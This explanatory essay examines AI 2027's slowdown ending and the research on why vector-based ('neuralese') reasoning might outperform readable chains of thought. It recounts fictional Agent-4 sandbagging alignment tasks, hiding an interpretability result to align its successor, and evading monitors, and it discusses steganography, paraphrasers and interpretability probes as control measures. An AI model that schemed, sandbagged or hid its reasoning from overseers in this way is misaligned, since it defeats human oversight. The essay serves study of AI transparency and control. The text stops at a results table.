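# Readable reasoning versus reasoning and memory in vectors: the capability penalty in AI 2027's slowdown ending

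## What does Safer-1 give up in AI 2027, and what does it lose?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month fictional forecast of how superhuman artificial intelligence might arrive. The AI Futures Project, the research group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on April 3, 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, which trails it by a few months. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues and humanity does not survive. In the "slowdown" ending, it retires the suspect system and builds a weaker replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 post on the Effective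 Altruism Forum, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

Why a readable system should be weaker at all has to do with how language models move information around.

### How a model gets from one thought to the next

A large language model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one and writes it. The new token then goes through the layers in turn. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

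Through a mechanism called attention, each layer can also use the vectors it stored while the model processed earlier tokens. These vectors are called keys and values, so the store is called the KV cache. Much of the model's earlier work therefore stays available in vector form, and the model doesn't have to write it down.

But each layer can read from the cache only what that same layer saved for earlier tokens. Suppose a model has 100 layers and reaches an intermediate result at layer 90. When it processes later tokens, it can use that result only from layer 91 upward, which leaves ten layers to build on it. If it needs more steps than that, it has to write the result out as a token and start again from layer 1.

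A model uses a chain of thought, which is text it writes to itself while working out an answer, to do calculations too long for one pass through its layers. It writes a partial result, takes it in again as input, computes the next one with its full stack of layers, and repeats this for as many pages as the problem needs. Because such long reasoning has to pass through text, human overseers can read it. *AI 2027* includes a real case from OpenAI, where researchers caught models cheating the grading system during a training run, in part because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought.

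AI 2027 uses "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does without writing it out as text. The model passes a vector from its residual stream directly back to its early layers, and that vector potentially carries over a thousand times as much information as a token. Hao and colleagues at Meta implemented the idea in 2024, and AI 2027 reproduces their diagram. The scenario compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss, who must keep writing notes to know what is going on a few minutes later. Such a person could do mathematics slowly and painfully, but would find it much easier if they could just remember.

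But people probably could not read the vectors. They would have to interpret them with limited tools or ask the model to translate its own thoughts, which is not much use if they suspect the model.

### Vectors in, vectors out

OpenBrain's systems reason in text up to and including Agent-2, which the company is still training in January 2027. Thousands of Agent-2 copies work as automated researchers, and by March they have helped OpenBrain make several algorithmic advances, including neuralese recurrence and memory, and iterated distillation and amplification. The latter is a training loop in which a model spends a lot of computation on a problem and a new model then learns to reach the same result with less. Agent-3 incorporates both advances. It codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.

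Agent-4 follows in September. It starts as a copy of Agent-3 and still keeps its reasoning and memory in vectors, but it gets far more training. That training changes its neuralese until Agent-3 can understand it no better than humans can understand Agent-3's. This is a serious problem for OpenBrain because Agent-3 is supposed to oversee Agent-4.

Because the overseers can't read Agent-4's thoughts, they have to rely on indirect signs. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when it adds random noise to them, almost as if they had been trying to do the tasks badly. Interpretability probes, which detect particular topics in a model's internal activity, detect deception and AI takeover when Agent-4's work gives it no reason to think about either. But the probes also give false alarms, and each anomaly has a possible innocent explanation. The safety team wants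 to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a transparent system, even if that system is less capable. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory bank and leaves Agent-4's way of thinking unchanged. Half a million copies lose their "telepathic" communication and have to send each other English messages on Slack, where weaker models read everything and researchers track down lies. The researchers also isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its previous research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict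 one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of interpreting neural networks and was hiding the solution so that it could align its successor to itself. Cutting the private channel between copies was enough to expose this, without anyone reading Agent-4's thoughts. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and reboots older models to continue the work.

The company then turns to the AIs' thoughts. It considers dozens of research agendas and puts most of its resources into "faithful chain of thought", the approach that produces Safer-1. The company forces each system to "think in English", as the AIs of 2025 did, and never trains the thoughts to look nice.

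The English reasoning would be of little use without the rule against training thoughts to look nice. If a company rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to produce it while still doing whatever it did before.

In three footnotes to this passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues give more detail about the design. Safer-1 builds on Agent-2's pretraining but removes the recurrence and vector-based memory. OpenBrain adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's text so that a code hidden in its word choice (steganography) is unlikely to survive. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and execute it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suspect that once AIs are becoming superhuman at AI research, leaving the thoughts alone will not be enough to keep them honest, though they expect researchers to have developed or at least explored stronger techniques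 by 2027. They expect Safer-1 to improve beyond its initial capability with further training and changes to its architecture.

In the footnotes, OpenBrain enlists Agent-4's help in training Safer-1 because it thinks that unassisted humans can no longer keep up with frontier research and that it can keep Agent-4 under control. This conflicts with the main text, where Agent-4 is already shut down by then.

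Safer-1 is as misaligned as Agent-4 because OpenBrain has kept most of the old training environment, which still rewards deception and power-seeking. But any substantial plotting shows up in Safer-1's chain of thought, where people notice it. Readable reasoning also constrains OpenBrain's executives, some of whom are fantasizing about AIs secretly loyal to them. Such an AI is much harder to disguise when other people can read what it is thinking.

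Readability also gives the alignment researchers something to work with. They try out many training methods, and after each one they read the chain of thought to see which of the company's intended goals and principles took hold. By January 2028 this has led to Safer-2, which is transparent, aligned, and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. (Safer-3, a month later, goes back to a more advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's.)

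### Reasoning, memory and messages

OpenBrain gives up three separate things when it gives up neuralese, and the story runs them together somewhat.

One is vector *reasoning*, the loop that carries an unfinished thought back to the early layers within a single copy. Safer-1 uses a written chain of thought instead. Like any transformer (the standard design for language models), it still computes in vectors inside each forward pass and looks back at vectors in its KV cache. "Thinking in English" means only that longer reasoning must be written out as text along the way.

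Safer-1 also gives up vector memory, which lasts beyond a single train of thought. Older AI agents kept their memories in text files. From Agent-3 on, long-term memory is a bundle of vectors, which is more compressed than text and as unreadable as the vector reasoning. The agents have several of these memory banks. Some last only for one task with many steps, and others are shared by all the agents that work for the same person or company, or that do the same type of job, such as programming.

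Copies of the model send each other messages as vectors. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, describes this in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) as a kind of telepathy, as if people could email each other their mental states. The shared memory bank seems to make this possible in the scenario, because the telepathy stops when OpenBrain locks the bank. Copies can exchange messages through any memory they can all write to and read from. But memory is also useful without messaging, since a single copy working alone for a week needs memory even though it has no other copy to message.

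These three are worth distinguishing because a company could give up one and keep the others. Agent-4, for example, has private thoughts but public messages between the vote and its shutdown. The dangers also differ. A model that reasons in vectors can scheme without an overseer seeing it. Half a million models that exchange vectors can scheme together, which is a much bigger problem. In Alexander's account, the heavily monitored AIs of the slowdown ending never manage to coordinate a successful plot. The scenario has only one figure for what all three contribute to capability, with no breakdown for each.

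### From 70 to 20

The scenario measures capability with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with its AIs as it would in 1.5 weeks without them.

- It covers better algorithms only. More computing power is the other source of AI progress, about half of the total by the authors' reckoning, and the multiplier leaves it out. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, the authors put the speed-up in overall progress at about 5.
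- It covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run. A model that thinks a hundred times faster than a person does not automatically give a multiplier of 100, because it still has to wait for results.
- It is a relative speed, so it does not promise endless progress. The authors imagine that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into diminishing returns.

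On this measure OpenBrain's systems develop as follows.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Long reasoning carried in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | text |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | text |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | vectors |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | vectors |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | vectors |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | vectors |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | text |

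The abandoned model could do about sixteen months of ordinary algorithmic research in a week. Safer-1, its readable replacement, does between four and five months' worth, and has "just barely" reached a multiplier of 20. AI 2027 attributes the drop to the changes that produced Safer-1, but doesn't estimate how much each one contributed. It calls its multipliers above about 25 "highly uncertain estimates", which assume that the AIs have become substantially better than the best humans at choosing experiments and learning from them.

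In the story, OpenBrain spends October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains its lead by getting more computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the trailing American AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. Without that intervention, the slowdown ending might have gone quite differently, since DeepCent is running a misaligned model of its own and cannot slow down without falling behind.

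### What the authors were unsure of

As far as AI 2027's authors knew, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not put neuralese into any of their frontier models as of April 2025. The authors guessed that this was because the performance gain was small relative to the loss in training efficiency.

Neuralese slows training because the model can no longer process tokens in parallel. When a model trains on an existing sentence such as "This is an example", all the tokens are available in advance, so it can learn to predict "is" from "This", "an" from "This is", and so on at the same time, which keeps the chips busy. With neuralese, the input at each position includes a vector that the model produces only after finishing the previous position. The model must therefore process the text one token at a time, and pretraining uses a very large amount of text.

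This objection has less force in the later stages of training, where a model learns by attempting tasks and has to generate its tokens one by one anyway. AI 2027 conjectures that companies had not added neuralese at this stage because current techniques offered limited gains, partly because post-training was still a small share of all training. It forecasts that better techniques and a larger share of post-training would make the tradeoff much better by April 2027. The 70 therefore assumes an improvement that nobody had made when the forecast was written. The dates were also uncertain. A November 2025 note from the authors explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

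According to AI 2027, the plot does not need neuralese in particular. Companies might instead train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret. Or it might become standard practice to train English chains of thought to look nice, and AIs might then become good at passing each other messages that seem benign to a monitor. Either would leave OpenBrain with much the same problem, but the capability lost by avoiding it could be very different. For example, a company that avoids the second problem by not training its models' chains of thought to look nice does not have to give up a faster architecture.

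Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the slowdown ending second, as their best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend it, and they think it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. In July 2026 they instead called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A company under such a deal would have less reason to fear the capability penalty, because its rivals would be going slowly too.

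AI 2027 also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. People would then notice misalignment much more easily, and the whole story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Alexander suggests that whatever technology makes neuralese practical might also yield interpreters for it. These would be models about as capable as GPT-4, too dumb to plot, that could read the vectors for people. A company could then try monitoring again without going back to English.

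## Why might reasoning in vectors be stronger than reasoning in words?

*AI 2027* briefly argues that neuralese would make a model more capable because a token carries very little information, and a model that needs more steps than it has layers must pass its reasoning through tokens. Researchers who work on latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate reasoning stays in its vectors, add that a vector can represent several possibilities at once, while a word commits the model to one.

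### How much fits in a token

When a model picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the choice conveys at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many. As Kokotajlo and colleagues point out, a token holds about as much information as one number in the vector. The model computes the full vector at its top layer, uses it to choose a token, and discards it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the AI safety group Aether, draws on the researcher Eric Drexler's thought that it would be strange if "mouth noises" were the best language for machines that can use such vectors.

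But 65,536 bits is only the vector's capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how much of that capacity a language model can use, by adjusting a vector until a model could reproduce a chosen text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, more than a thousand English words. If such a vector captured what the text means, a model should be able to work from it as well as from the text, but *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that models lose capability when they try. This suggests that a vector can store a long text without capturing its meaning in a form the model can readily use.

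The vector also contains no new facts about the problem, because the model computed it from text it already has. Feeding the vector back saves the model from repeating that computation. The benefit depends mostly on how much computation this saves, and little on the ratio of 3,900.

Much of the model's finished work already reaches later tokens through the KV cache, which passes on whole vectors from earlier ones. But an ordinary transformer lacks a wide path from its higher layers back to its lower ones. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call the cached work "depth-frozen" because only layers above the one that produced it can use it. The top layer's output isn't cached. To build on that work from layer 1, the model must either describe its intermediate state in tokens or recompute it at each new position. The 16.6 bits are the capacity of only the link from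 the top layer back to the bottom.

### Steps between one piece of text and the next

Suppose a model has 96 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before. A 960-step calculation then takes ten passes through the layers. Between passes, the model has to write its result as text and read it back in, so an overseer can read nine intermediate results. The model's hidden serial depth, which is the number of dependent steps it can compute before a result must pass through text, is 96.

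A model that feeds its vectors back needs the same ten passes, but it doesn't have to put anything into text until step 960. Wang and colleagues point out that their own design, which feeds the top-layer vector back along with each token, doesn't add steps. Each new token still takes one pass through the layers, so T tokens and L layers allow about T × L steps with or without the vectors.

The advantage of reasoning in vectors depends on how much information the model must carry from one step to the next. If an intermediate result is a single digit, one token can carry it, and a model reasoning in words needs no more passes than one reasoning in vectors. If the result takes 500 bits to state, the model reasoning in words needs at least 31 tokens, and it produces only one token per pass. With nine such results to pass on, it needs at least 280 passes in total, while a model that can pass on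 the whole vector needs ten. This arithmetic doesn't show how often real intermediate results are closer to the single digit or to the 500 bits.

A transformer can do more than one step of reasoning per layer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a puzzle that amounts to tracking an object through a list of rotations, with 60 possible orientations. Without writing anything, a model with two layers could track about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The number of rotations per layer rose from about 4 in the shallowest model to about 14 in the deepest, presumably because the network learns to combine several rotations at once.

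The models still had a limit, and on lists far beyond it they did no better than guessing. A four-layer model that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. Models that wrote down only every second orientation, or fewer, stayed at chance. A four-layer model can manage 30 rotations in one pass, so the theoretical limit doesn't fully explain this failure, and part of it probably comes from training. A model that takes a fixed number of vector steps has the same kind of limit. It can handle longer lists, but it will still fail if the list is long enough.

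Layer counts are hard to compare across architectures because "layer" has no exact definition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore measures hidden serial depth, which it calls "opaque serial depth", by counting elementary operations along the longest path that avoids readable text. Each operation may combine only two numbers, so adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds of pairwise additions. By this count, Google's open Gemma 3 models have a hidden depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest version examined and 11,662 for the largest.

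What matters most is how the total grows as the model thinks for longer. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up.

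For the 96-layer model above, with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives a hidden depth of 96 × 82 = 7,872. Reasoning in text doesn't increase that depth no matter how much the model writes, even if it keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other copies. Taking 1,000 steps in vectors would raise it to nearly 8 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose hidden depth exceeded 17,000.

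The measure depends on a judgement about what people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a stretch of text and revises it over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, the depth is up to about 48 times greater, though in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues also count a garbled chain of thought as text if it developed from ordinary pretraining, because they want a number a company can calculate before training the model. So a low hidden depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

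### Several paths at once

Suppose a model has a map of one-way roads and must work out which of two towns can be reached from a starting town. If it reasons in writing, it names one town at a time, and when it reaches a dead end it has to go back and try another road. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, a vector that never has to become a word could, in principle, represent several possible next steps at once.

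Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out in detail how a transformer with only two layers could do this. They give each town its own direction in the vector space, at right angles to all the others, so that the model can add towns together and still tell them apart. The first thought is simply the vector for the starting town. At each step, attention picks out every road that leaves any town in the current sum and adds the town at the other end. A further operation then removes faint traces of towns that don't belong and gives the remaining ones equal weight. After c steps the thought is

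t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over every town v in V_c),

where V_c is the set of towns within c steps of the start, |V_c| is the number of towns in it, and u_v is the vector for town v. If roads run from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, the thoughts are A, then (A + B + C)/√3, then (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. At the end, the model compares the sum with the two candidate towns and picks the one it contains.

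This takes about as many steps as the diameter of the map, which is the number of roads between the two towns furthest apart. The best known general method for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in writing needs on the order of n² steps for n towns. With 1,000 towns and a diameter of ten, reasoning in vectors would take about ten vectors, while reasoning in writing would take roughly a million tokens.

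But nobody has proved that reasoning in words needs anywhere near that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave such a proof to future work. On a map with few roads, an ordinary search program needs only a few thousand operations, so the figure of a million may be due more to the method of proof than to a weakness of reasoning in words.

In the exact construction, superposition also needs a longer vector when there are more towns, and each town's share of the sum shrinks as more are added. The sum records which towns the model can reach but not the route to each. This suits a search in which every candidate is a single point on a map. It is less clear how superposition would help a researcher choose between five experimental designs that each take a page to describe.

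Models can learn this method through training, at least on a small scale. On puzzles with three or four steps, a two-layer model that reasoned in vectors was nearly always right. With a written chain, the same model got about 75% and a 12-layer model got 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Zhu and colleagues had trained the vector model only on correct routes, yet its vectors also gave weight to other towns at the edge of the search. However, the written chains each followed a single route. A chain that listed all the open candidates at every step would have been longer but a stronger comparison.

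### What the theorems establish

Theorists have also studied what a transformer can compute by treating a forward pass as a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. These circuits can solve a class of problems called TC⁰, which includes multiplying and sorting numbers. Under standard conjectures, the class does not include following an arbitrary sequence of state changes, such as the rotations above, or deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way roads.

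*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this changes when the model can write steps before it answers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way map problem |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the rotation puzzle |
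| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row matters most for the capability penalty. Given enough steps, a model that reasons in writing can solve everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A model that takes polynomially many deterministic steps in vectors can't go beyond that, because a computer could simulate it. On these results, vectors don't make a new class of problems solvable and could only let a model solve some problems faster or with less computation. *13 Arguments* describes neuralese as strictly more powerful "in the limit", which may be right about efficiency.

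Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show where that saving would come from. A knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds, because all the matches in a round can happen at once. Many calculations can be split into rounds in the same way. Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can do such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations (the matches), while latent reasoning needs only as many steps as there are rounds. They also prove, under standard conjectures, that for some problems a short written chain cannot do what an equally short run of latent steps can. In their small experiments, a looped transformer (a model that runs the same layers several times) evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a written chain of 64 steps reached 82.5%.

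The latent model has to be large enough to process all the matches of a round at once, so in the proof its number of parameters grows with the size of the problem, while the writing model's does not. Each loop also recomputes the whole sequence. Xu and Sato argue that comparing numbers of steps is fair if what matters is how long a user waits, since modern chips handle that kind of parallel work well. The comparison would be less fair for a company that is short of chips.

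Xu and Sato's other main result favours reasoning in words. A model writing a chain of thought usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can run algorithms that depend on chance, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has by testing a random sample of possible answers. Latent reasoning, as they define it, involves no chance until the model produces output. They prove that a written chain can therefore do some approximate counting and sampling that latent reasoning cannot.

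The proof assumes that some of these counting problems have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one. This assumption is shaky because many complexity theorists expect that efficient deterministic methods can always replace efficient randomised ones. Engineers could also add random noise to the vectors.

These results don't show how large the gain would be in practice. The theorems describe how the number of steps grows as problems get larger without limit, but a company wants to know how a particular model will do on problems of a particular size. The constructions also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For example, He and colleagues found that models without a chain of thought scored 25% on lists of 128 in a version of their puzzle that a single pass can solve in theory.

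It is also unclear how much of AI research consists of steps that can be done in parallel, like the matches in one round of a tournament, and how much is a long chain in which each step depends on the last. Researchers spend some of their time waiting for experiments to finish, which fits neither description.

### The case for words

Choosing a token works like rounding a number. If the vector for "seven" comes out slightly wrong, the model still writes 7, and the next pass starts from an exact 7. A model that feeds the vector back instead passes on the error too. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that such errors grow exponentially if each step amplifies them. At 10% per step, an error becomes 117 times larger in 50 steps. Even when the steps don't amplify old errors, they keep adding new ones. But rounding only removes small errors. If an error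 is large enough to change the token, the model writes the wrong number and continues from it.

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested this with VITAL, a method that writes out some tokens and leaves the rest of the reasoning in vectors. The researchers added random noise to a small language model's vectors while it solved school mathematics problems. VITAL's accuracy held up clearly better than that of Coconut, the fully latent method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tokens VITAL wrote out included proportionally more numbers and fewer filler words than an ordinary chain of thought, which suggests that exact values are the part most worth writing down.

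Vectors don't have to drift. The graph-search construction cleans up its vector at every step. Wang and colleagues found that their feedback loop became unstable when they ran it for longer than they had trained it, but they fixed this by giving the model slightly more feedback in 3% of its training batches. The loop then stayed stable through 30 rounds, ten times as many as in training.

A second advantage of words is that people have written down an enormous amount of step-by-step reasoning, which a model learns from during pretraining. No comparable collection of vector thoughts exists, so a latent reasoner has to develop its own way of thinking during training, which usually means giving up processing tokens in parallel. *13 Arguments* adds that a useful model eventually has to produce essays, emails and code. It may not gain much by keeping its concepts in vectors if they are close to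 human ones, and it has to translate them if they are far from human ones.

Longer passes also take more time per example, so a company that wants to finish a training run within about six months can train on fewer examples. However, companies once used around 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, and that gap has since narrowed a great deal. This helps the case for vectors, which are less of a handicap in later training. The post also argues against neuralese on the grounds that nobody had made it work at scale, but reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design have since weakened that point.

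Text can also be useful to the model that wrote it. One commenter on the post suggests that a model could reread its chain of thought, find where it went wrong, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake", and continue from there. Developers could then train the model on the edited version if it led to better answers. The post's author replies that models that reason in vectors might learn to reflect on their vectors too, but agrees this could be much harder.

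Most of these arguments are against replacing words with vectors, and they are much weaker against adding vectors to words. The model that Wang and colleagues built still writes an ordinary token at every step, so it can learn from human text and reread what it wrote. It also passes along a vector with each token, which gives it the hidden depth of a latent reasoner under Sheffield and colleagues' definition. *AI 2027* describes Agent-3's neuralese similarly, as an addition to the model's written scratchpad. Such a model could write pages of sensible English while doing the important steps in its vectors.

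## What have models that think in continuous vectors achieved?

*AI 2027* cites *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) as a working example of neuralese. The paper introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and tested it on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Later methods have scored higher and run on larger models, but most of them use Coconut's basic step, and they have run into many of the same difficulties.

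### Coconut

A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it works like any other language model. A special marker switches it into latent mode, where it uses the vector from its top layer as its next input, instead of choosing a word and using that word's vector. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to language mode and it writes its answer.

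GPT-2 had never received its own top-layer vectors as input, so it had to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues taught it by training it on written solutions and gradually removing them. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

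1. The model first learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. The researchers delete the first step from the training example and put two continuous thoughts in its place. The model now has to write the second step without having written the first.
3. They delete the second step and then the third, adding two continuous thoughts each time, until the model produces six vectors and goes straight to the answer.

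At each stage, training scores only the text that remains, so the first two vectors can hold anything that makes that text easier to predict, not necessarily "10 × 3 = 30". The gradual schedule was essential. A model trained with six vectors from the start solved 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, no better than a model that answers immediately.

They also tested the model on two sets of logic puzzles with invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus"), where it must work out which category something belongs to. They created one of the sets, ProsQA, whose puzzles have many dead ends.

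| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 16.5% | 42.9%, 25 tokens | 34.1%, 8 tokens |
| ProntoQA (logic) | 93.8% | 98.8%, 93 tokens | 99.8%, 9 tokens |
| ProsQA (logic with dead ends) | 76.7% | 77.5%, 49 tokens | 97.0%, 14 tokens |

Written reasoning scored almost nine points higher than Coconut on arithmetic but used three times as many tokens. When Hao and colleagues trained models to skip written steps to use fewer tokens, accuracy fell quickly, and Coconut was more accurate with the same number of tokens.

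On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher. Hao and colleagues thought this was because a vector can keep several paths open at once, an idea that Zhu and colleagues later worked out in theory. To check, they made the model switch to words after one or two vectors and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next categories. In one puzzle, the most likely category after the first vector had a probability of only 33%. After the second, a category from a different branch had a probability of 87%.

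One of the paper's own control experiments makes this explanation doubtful. It kept the training schedule but replaced every continuous thought with the same fixed "pause" token. Accuracy on the ProsQA puzzles, where Coconut had beaten written reasoning, barely changed, at 96.6%, so the vectors made almost no difference there. They mattered much more on GSM8K, the arithmetic test where Coconut had lost to written reasoning. Accuracy there dropped to 24.1% without them.

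### CODI and mixtures of words

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) closed most of the gap with written reasoning on arithmetic by training one model as both teacher and student. The teacher works through the written solution, while the student gets only the question and produces six continuous thoughts before answering. Training pulls the student's internal vectors toward the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", which comes after the reasoning and just before the answer. The student can match the teacher there without imitating the individual steps.

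With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K, against 44.1% for written reasoning, and ran about 2.7 times faster. With Llama-3.2-1B, a larger Meta model of about a billion parameters, it solved 55.6% against 61.6%, so the gap grew from 0.4 points to 6. Coconut's gap also grew in a replication in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), from 8.5 points on GPT-2 to 23.7 on Llama. Coconut did better on Llama in an earlier run by Shen's group, but still trailed written reasoning by 16 points. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but vectors didn't catch up with the larger model in these results.

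Another group of methods stays closer to words. Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%. Normally it would pick one of the two. *Soft Thinking* (2025) instead feeds back a blend, 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "subtract". In general the next input is

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of word i and eᵢ is its input vector. This works with an existing model and needs no training. It also keeps the reasoning fairly readable, since anyone can look up which words went into the blend and in what proportion.

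*Soft Thinking* reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning on mathematics and programming. But *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes a later analysis in which models relied mostly on the most likely word in the blend. In that case, the method amounts to always choosing that word, and the model isn't exploring several paths. A model trained only on single words has had no reason to learn how to interpret a blend that is 60% "add".

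### Reinforcement learning

Most of the progress in written reasoning since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes every token in the better attempts more likely. This method requires the attempts to differ and each step to have a probability. With continuous thoughts, the same question always leads to the same vectors, and the model never assigns a probability to a vector.

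*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, so that each attempt produces slightly different vectors. It fits a bell curve to these variations to give each vector something like a probability. The model also learns when to stop thinking. With CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems rose from 54.6% to 55.0%. Coconut on the same model improved more, from 22.3% to 25.0%, and its chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right rose from 25.5% to 31.9%.

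You et al. also report that CODI with their training beats written reasoning on GSM8K by 1.2 points. Their written-reasoning baseline scored about 54%. With written reasoning on the same Llama model, Shen et al. measured 61.6% and Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 59.4%, so the advantage probably depends on a weak baseline.

The largest matched comparison appears to be in *Latent-GRPO* (2026), from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. One copy learned to reason in writing, and another learned from the same training data to reason in blends of words like those in *Soft Thinking*. Both then went through reinforcement learning.

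Ordinary GRPO made the latent copy's training collapse. One reason is that a problem may have two good first steps. A model that reasons in text picks one, but a latent model rewarded for both can drift toward their average, which may not work, just as a driver who can pass a tree on either side shouldn't steer between the two routes. This fits poorly with the theory that the main strength of vectors is blending paths. To address the problem, the researchers rewarded only one version of the first step and changed the random noise that makes attempts differ.

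| Test | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2%, 2,982 tokens | 80.4%, 929 tokens |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 16.6%, 7,500 tokens | 26.6%, 2,548 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8%, 6,815 tokens | 23.2%, 1,735 tokens |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.3%, 4,568 tokens | 36.7%, 1,384 tokens |
| Average | 37.5%, 5,466 tokens | 41.7%, 1,649 tokens |

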